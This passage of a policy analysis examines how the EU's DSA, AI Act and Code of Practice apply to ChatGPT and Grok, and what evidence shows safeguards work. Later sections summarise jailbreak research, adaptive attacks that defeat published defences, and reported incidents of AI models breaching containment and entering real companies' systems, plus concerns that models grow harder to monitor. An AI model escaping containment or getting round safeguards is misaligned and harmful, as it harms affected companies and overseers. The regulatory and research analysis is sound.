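Article 38 requires OpenAI to offer a version of any recommender system that works without profiling. A social network can meet this duty with a chronological feed. ChatGPT selects sources and then blends them into one answer, so users cannot easily see how it ranked them. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's use of "memory", which carries personal details from one conversation to the next, should count as profiling. Letting users switch memory off and open a temporary chat might then satisfy the article.

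Details that a user reveals within one conversation, such as an illness or a political view, still shape later answers, and she finds it unclear how Article 38 applies to them. Ignoring them would make the product much worse, since someone who has just mentioned a nut allergy wants the next recipe to leave out nuts. A sensible rule might allow the product to use a fact for the task the user gave, but not to guess, say, which newspapers the user would like to see cited.

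Advertising raises a more immediate problem. On 24 August, a week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets. Users of the free version and the low-cost Go subscription see sponsored cards under the answers, matched to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product may be relevant.

Under Article 39, the public archive must show whether an advertiser targeted particular groups of users and the main parameters it used to do so. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each advertisement, so that outsiders can see whether a company may ask for its advertisement to appear when someone describes symptoms. She thinks OpenAI may object, since a topic is arguably not a group of people. That objection is rather formal, because an advertiser that picks conversations about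 depression reaches much the same people as one that picks users with depression.

The designation also partly makes up for the Code not giving researchers access to data. From January, vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI under Article 40. AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to examine whether Google's AI-written summaries divert readers from news sites, and researchers could examine whether ChatGPT does the same to the sources it cites. A separate right to publicly accessible data will probably yield less, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

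### Does compliance with the DSA count under the AI Act?

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models that companies put inside large platforms are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework to the extent that they are part of a designated service. The AI Act's corresponding duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the models.

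The presumption makes sense for a risk such as political bias in answers, because the DSA explicitly covers that risk and a second assessment of the same answers in the same product would add little. But the presumption extends only to "corresponding" duties. Of the four duties in Article 55, only the one to assess and mitigate risk clearly has a counterpart in the DSA.

It also covers only the designated service. OpenAI sells access to its models to other businesses, and ChatGPT's designation does not affect their products. The company would still need a full assessment of the model for those customers. A platform that trained a model only for its own use would benefit more.

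Recital 118 of the AI Act is harder to apply when the platform and the model come from different companies. Article 55 of the Act binds the model's provider, while Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA bind the platform. If a social network installed another firm's model, the network's assessment would have to count as fulfilling that firm's duty, even though the firm took no part in it, and the recital does not explain how it could.

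The presumption's exception is also awkward. Companies look for loss of control, the clearest example of a risk outside the DSA, mainly through the tests that the AI Act and the Code require. A provider that relied on the presumption and skipped those tests might never identify the risk that would end the presumption, and the recital does not specify who else has to look for it.

A recital also cannot create an exemption by itself, and the articles of the AI Act contain no matching presumption. A cautious provider would therefore use its DSA work as evidence and still complete the Code's process. OpenAI cannot gain much from the recital before January, because the DSA duties the presumption depends on do not yet apply to ChatGPT.

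### Who investigates AI inside a very large platform?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, gives the AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act against providers of AI systems that constitute a very large platform or form part of one. With some exceptions, the Office also has sole power where the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. ChatGPT meets both tests. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

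A national AI authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules can therefore no longer pursue OpenAI directly. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act. Businesses that use ChatGPT, for instance to sort job applications, remain under national supervision.

The Commission supervises the service under the DSA, and both the AI system and the model under the AI Act. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the "first point of entry" for AI systems inside designated services is the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

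This is weaker than the presumption in recital 118. A company that has done the work the DSA requires has prepared the documents the Commission will read first, but it has no assurance that the AI Office will be satisfied with them. It may still have to answer to more than one set of officials. The Omnibus does not repeal recital 118, and its own recital 32 concerns AI systems, so the two recitals are compatible.

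The AI Office's powers over these systems resemble the Commission's under the DSA. It can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to give access to the system, and make a company's commitments binding, as the Commission did with TikTok Lite. It must present preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the law. It can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

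The Commission has yet to adopt rules on some procedural details. The Omnibus provides for an implementing act that specifies the five-year limitation periods, including what interrupts them, and for rules on how a company under investigation gets access to the file. These rules can cover only procedural matters, so they cannot move a case from the AI Office to another authority.

Under recital 32, the Commission's teams may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI gave the AI Office a document showing that a model often invents polling dates, the DSA staff could not rely on it without OpenAI's consent, though they could presumably request the same document under the DSA. The rule protects companies from having evidence they provided for one purpose used for another, but it also means that the two teams may have to build their cases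 separately.

The authorities must avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct, and must take earlier final fines into account so that the total stays proportionate. They may still bring two cases about one product, because a missing DSA risk assessment and a breach of the AI Act are different failures, even if the same incident exposes both.

### Two harms in ChatGPT

Under this arrangement, the DSA covers false answers about an election, and the Code covers help with a cyber-attack. The table applies both sets of rules to ChatGPT as they will stand from January 2027. The measures in it are inferred from the texts, because OpenAI has not yet published a DSA risk assessment.

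| | Misleading election answers | Help with a cyber-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the DSA | Listed, as an effect on elections and civic discourse | Covered mainly as a risk to public security |
| Measures under Article 35(1) | (d) test which sources ChatGPT selects; (f) set up an election team; (i) link to the electoral authority | (b) ban misuse and close accounts; (d) test and adapt the system |
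| Risk under the Code | Specified only if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Specified, as cyber offence |
| Measures under the Code | Evaluation and mitigation, if the risk is systemic | Evaluation, risk tiers, filters, refusals, staged access |
| Urgent report under the Code | Unlikely to be due | Within 2 or 5 days if a serious attack follows |
| Overlap | Deliberate manipulation of voters | One filter has to satisfy both texts |
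| Gap | Honest errors in smaller chatbots, and perhaps in ChatGPT's answers without a search | No duty to weigh users' rights outside designated services |

A week before a national election, a user might ask ChatGPT whether they can vote by text message. If ChatGPT searches the web, it can find the electoral authority's page and link to it. If it relies on its training instead, it may repeat outdated rules. Olaizola Rosenblat recounts that OpenAI added search partly because the early chatbot was unreliable on current events. The answers most likely to be wrong, those given without a search, are therefore also the ones least clearly covered by the designation.

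OpenAI could avoid much of that dispute by making ChatGPT search whenever someone asks how, where or when to vote. This would be a measure under letter (d) and would follow the Commission's advice to base answers about elections on official sources. ChatGPT can still find a false page or misread a correct one, so OpenAI would also need to test the answers in each national language.

The Code adds little here, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong is not distorting beliefs strategically, so the error does not count as harmful manipulation. OpenAI could also argue, as with other hallucinations, that the risk is not systemic. But if someone uses ChatGPT to write thousands of deceptive messages, each adapted to a different voter, the Code's measures against harmful manipulation apply to the model, and any very large platform that carries the messages has its own duties under Article 35.

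The gap is wider for smaller chatbots. A company could build an election assistant on the same OpenAI model and attract 5 million EU users. The company would have no systemic-risk duties under the DSA, and OpenAI would have wide discretion under the Code over how to handle ordinary errors. Consumer law or national election law might help, but nobody would have to assess the risk to the election as a whole.

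By contrast, the Code covers a request for help breaking into a hospital's computers more fully than the DSA does. The Code's full process applies, including when other companies build the model into their products. The DSA would require OpenAI to consider threats to public security that stem from ChatGPT, but it contains no comparable test of what the model can do. OpenAI will probably reuse evidence from its work for the Code in its DSA assessment.

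Here the DSA mainly limits the safeguards. A filter that blocks every question about software flaws would hinder attackers, but also the people who repair hospital systems. Only Article 35 expressly requires a provider to consider fundamental rights, so OpenAI may have to justify the filter's side effects in ChatGPT but not in the version it sells to developers. In practice, it would make sense to keep one justification for both versions.

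### Grok on X

In the Grok case, X was already subject to the DSA when users had its chatbot undress people in photographs, including children, and posted the results on the same network.

X's duties to assess new functions and mitigate their risks already covered Grok, so the Commission did not need to make a new designation. ChatGPT needed its own designation, which came ten months after OpenAI reported about 120 million EU users in October 2025. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

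On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. This is separate from the €120 million fine it had imposed on X the month before for breaches involving the advertising archive and other matters. PPC Land's account of DSA enforcement up to 31 August 2026 lists the opening of the Grok investigation but no preliminary findings or decision. The DSA sets no deadline for ending a case. The Commission took 19 months from opening its case against the marketplace Temu to fining it, and at that pace a decision on Grok would come in August 2027.

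The Commission could hardly have based the investigation on the Code. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers until August 2026, more than six months after it opened the case. The Code's content would not have helped much either, because capability tiers fit this kind of abuse poorly.

If the same thing happened today, the AI Office could investigate Grok as an AI system inside a very large platform. Since 2 December, it could also consider the ban on "nudification" apps. The DSA case would still be the natural way to examine how X let the images spread. But if someone made such an image in a separate Grok app and sent it privately to the victim's classmates, X's duties under Article 35 would not apply, and the case would rest on the AI Act and national criminal law.

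## How is a measure shown to work, and what does the evidence say?

A company can adopt every measure on a list without knowing whether any of them works. For example, a company that adds an age check to its video service might show that the check exists, that it turns away test accounts registered as children, that fewer children now use the service, or that fewer children come to harm. Reducing harm is the aim, and it is by far the hardest of the four to show.

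### What does a company have to prove?

Article 35 requires platforms' measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it does not set a test of effectiveness. The provider decides what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, though an auditor or the Commission may later disagree.

Appendix 3.3 of the Code is more specific. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory's model evaluations must assess how effective its safety mitigations are, including under attack. The signatory must take into account:

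- how far the mitigations work as planned;
- how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them;
- how likely their effectiveness is to change in future.

A provider with a filter against biological misuse could address the first point by testing the filter on a set of known dangerous requests. The second requires results from skilled attackers and, after release, from real use. The third requires a forecast, such as whether a new tool will make the filter easier to defeat, and there is no standard method for making one.

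The more a signatory relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. A filter that sometimes fails does little damage if the model gives a novice no useful help even with every safeguard switched off. But if the unprotected model would help a great deal, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards, and a few hundred test prompts would hardly be enough.

Evidence also goes out of date, so signatories run lighter tests between full assessments. They define the trigger points for these tests in advance, for example by time, training computation or user access. The tests need not meet the appendix's standards. If safeguards weaken, that can also trigger an early review of the signatory's framework.

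The appendix sets no pass mark, and it concerns how well safeguards hold rather than how much harm they prevent. Article 35 targets the risk itself, so on paper a platform has more to prove than a model provider, but the evidence platforms have published is weaker.

### The European Board's two reports

Article 35(2) of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, together with the Commission, to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for mitigating them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025 and its second on 1 July 2026, but neither report names a best practice.

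For the second report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) used the published risk assessments that providers of 23 platforms and two search engines had submitted between 17 February 2025 and 16 February 2026. It also used published audit reports, advertising archives, other transparency data, and input from civil society organisations and researchers.

Risks to children, including grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design, were among the most prominent. The Board also noted that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some services. The measures it lists to protect children include age restrictions, warning labels, software that matches uploads against known abuse images, and default settings that switch off autoplay and infinite scrolling for minors.

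The Board did not test whether these measures worked. It calls them reported practices, warns readers not to take them as "best" or even "good" practices, and does not offer the report as guidance on compliance. For example, the report notes that some platforms switch off autoplay for minors, but it does not show whether those minors then spend less time on the service.

Watolla (2026) criticised the first report on these grounds in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, written for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. She found that the Board listed measures without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, although Article 35 requires all three. Readers also could not trace most claims to a source. The Board highlighted the spread of false information in crises but left out the crisis protocols that LinkedIn,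 TikTok and X had reported.

Her objection that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing. She cites its remark that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but this more naturally means that the Board was declining to confirm that the risks had occurred.

The second report partly addresses her criticism. It groups measures by type of service, such as social media, marketplaces and search engines, whereas the first mostly followed the lettered points of Article 35. The Board still leaves any judgement of best practice to future editions. It may be reluctant to praise a measure that the Commission could later find inadequate, but the DSA requires it to report best practices every year.

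### Ratings before and after mitigation

Many companies publish two ratings for each risk, one as it would be without any mitigation (the inherent risk) and one with the mitigations in place (the residual risk). The difference between the two looks like a measurement of the mitigations' effect. In the 2024 assessments that Watolla compares, Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before mitigation and tier 2 after, hate speech at tier 4 before and tier 2 after, and intellectual property infringement at tier 2 both times.

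Nobody has observed Facebook without moderation, so the first rating in each pair is an estimate. The fall from 5 to 2 is therefore Meta's opinion of its own work. That opinion may be well informed, since Meta has data that outsiders lack, but outsiders can't check it from the tiers alone.

The ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, and Google used no scale. Watolla wants the Board to include the companies' evaluations of their own measures. That would be useful only if the Board also examined the data behind them, because without that data the evaluations would just be more opinions from the companies.

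### Where the Commission has found measures wanting

The Commission can look at the underlying data when it investigates. Its preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 against TikTok are the clearest example of how it judges effectiveness under Article 35. They concern compulsive use, which the Commission linked to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

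TikTok had screen-time tools and parental controls to reduce this risk. The Commission considered that the time prompts were too easy to dismiss and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It suggested changing the app's basic design, for example by disabling infinite scrolling over time and introducing effective screen breaks.

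In June 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against the marketplace AliExpress under Articles 34 and 35. AliExpress had a policy of penalising traders who repeatedly offered illegal products, but in the Commission's view did not enforce it properly. The Commission also found failures in the company's moderation systems that dishonest traders could exploit. On the same day it made binding a set of commitments AliExpress had offered on other concerns.

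In both cases the measure existed, but the Commission objected that it did too little. After preliminary findings, the company can examine the file and reply, and the Commission may change its mind before it decides.

The Temu case was more about Article 34, at least in the preliminary findings of July 2025. The Commission found that Temu had assessed its risks using general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace, which may have led to inadequate mitigation. The Commission has since fined the company.

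In its findings on Temu, the Commission relied on a mystery shopping exercise, which found that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. The exercise provides evidence about what reaches consumers, and anyone can repeat it. If the share of unsafe toys in a comparable sample fell sharply after Temu changed its checks, that would be a much better argument that the changes worked than a lower risk tier in Temu's own assessment.

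### Platforms could run experiments

Platforms can often get stronger evidence by giving a measure to some users at random and withholding it from others. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to the measure.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. The researchers switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change significantly.

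The chronological feed improved one kind of exposure, worsened another, and had no detectable effect on the outcome many people cared about. A risk assessment that listed only "chronological feed offered" would leave out all three results. The experiment was limited because Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking around the election, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed. It also could not show what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed at once.

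### What experts expected to work on models

When the drafters wrote the Code, there was little evidence of this kind about models, and expert opinion partly filled the gap. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer, Schreier and colleagues, December 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 mitigations taken from the literature. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

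Three measures came out on top:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information;
- third-party audits of models before release;
- risk assessments before release.

In the survey, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these three measures were effective in each of the four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures. All three have counterparts in the Code.

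The survey shows what experts believed in 2024. The three measures they favoured most mainly produce information, so their value depends on what companies and regulators do with the results, which the survey can't measure. For example, an audit can reveal that a filter lets through content it should block, but somebody then has to repair the filter or hold the model back.

### How well do model safeguards hold?

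Researchers have since tested safeguards directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters also raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

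This is a real comparison, with and without the measure, and it includes the side effects. A platform's residual risk rating has neither feature.

Human attackers had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that defeats the safeguards across most dangerous questions. If attackers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, we can be 95% confident from this result that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, but a popular model could easily attract that much effort in a day.

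Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. In an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a universal jailbreak. This fits the calculation, although the two versions differed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a successor needs less compute, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and gave strong protection in over 1,700 hours of attacks.

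The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the effort needed to break them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, a roughly fortyfold increase. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

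*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. It retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The earlier tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks designed for something else. This strongly supports the second point in Appendix 3.3, and it is a reason to treat any near-perfect score with some suspicion until a capable attacker has tried to lower it.

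AI agents are also vulnerable to repeated attempts to make them break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million such attempts against 22 agents. Over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably more robust.

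For models whose weights anyone can download, the relevant test is whether a safeguard survives further training. The biological data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after the initial training. This is good evidence that the filtering is durable, but the test used a limited amount of further training and fairly small models.

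Evidence is limited on the third point in Appendix 3.3, whether a safeguard will keep working. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra no longer refused some requests that its predecessor had refused, so earlier test results may not hold for a new model.

Incidents also provide evidence about whether safeguards work. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar cases. These incidents show that containment failed in practice, which laboratory scores cannot show. Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate, however, because they don't know how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

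### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office can ask for such numbers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55 of the AI Act.

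Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

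The Commission did not send these questions to some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to a separate set of questions about copyright and training data. If so, far fewer companies may have had to explain their safeguards.

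As Virkkunen described them, the questions are mostly about practices. A developer could answer the monitoring question by accurately describing its classifiers without saying how often they miss something. According to Constantin, she added in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is closer to a question about performance.

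The answers to the August questions do not appear to be public. By 9 October, in a later round, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed to requests after that date. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the two companies had to disclose: every instance in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

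A full list of breaches would be clearly better than press reports. The AI Office would also need the number of test runs to calculate a failure rate. To judge the companies' changes, it would need both figures from before and after those changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can always say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model.

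The Commission can itself evaluate a model instead of relying on such an answer. The rules for these evaluations have been in force since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that they cover how a provider must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

### Which evidence measures less harm?

Very little of it does. The table sorts the main evidence by what it can support.

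| Evidence | What it compares | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's reports | Nothing | Companies report having the measures |
| Residual risk ratings | A company's estimates with and without its measures | The company believes they work |
| TikTok findings (preliminary) | Safety tools against signs of compulsive use | The tools exist but do too little |
| Mystery shopping on Temu | Products on sale against EU rules | Unsafe products still reach shoppers |
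| Chronological feed experiment | Randomly chosen users with and without the measure | Exposure changed, attitudes did not |
| Tests of Anthropic's filters | The same model with and without filters | Far fewer attacks succeed in tests |
| Expert survey of 2024 | Opinions | Experts expected the measures to work |

The feed experiment comes closest to measuring harm, and it found no improvement in polarisation. The filter tests measured successful jailbreaks rather than harm, and found a large reduction. It is unknown how many real-world attacks the filters have prevented.

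We may never know whether safeguards against the gravest risks from models work. Suppose that without safeguards a kind of catastrophe would happen on average once a century. Even if the safeguards did nothing, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without one, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that they work. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 is a sensible way to request it.

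Platforms have less excuse for not measuring results. Scams, unsafe toys and lost sleep among teenagers are common enough to count, and a company with 45 million users can detect even small changes within weeks. In the next round of risk assessments, the Commission could ask platforms for these counts from before and after each major measure.
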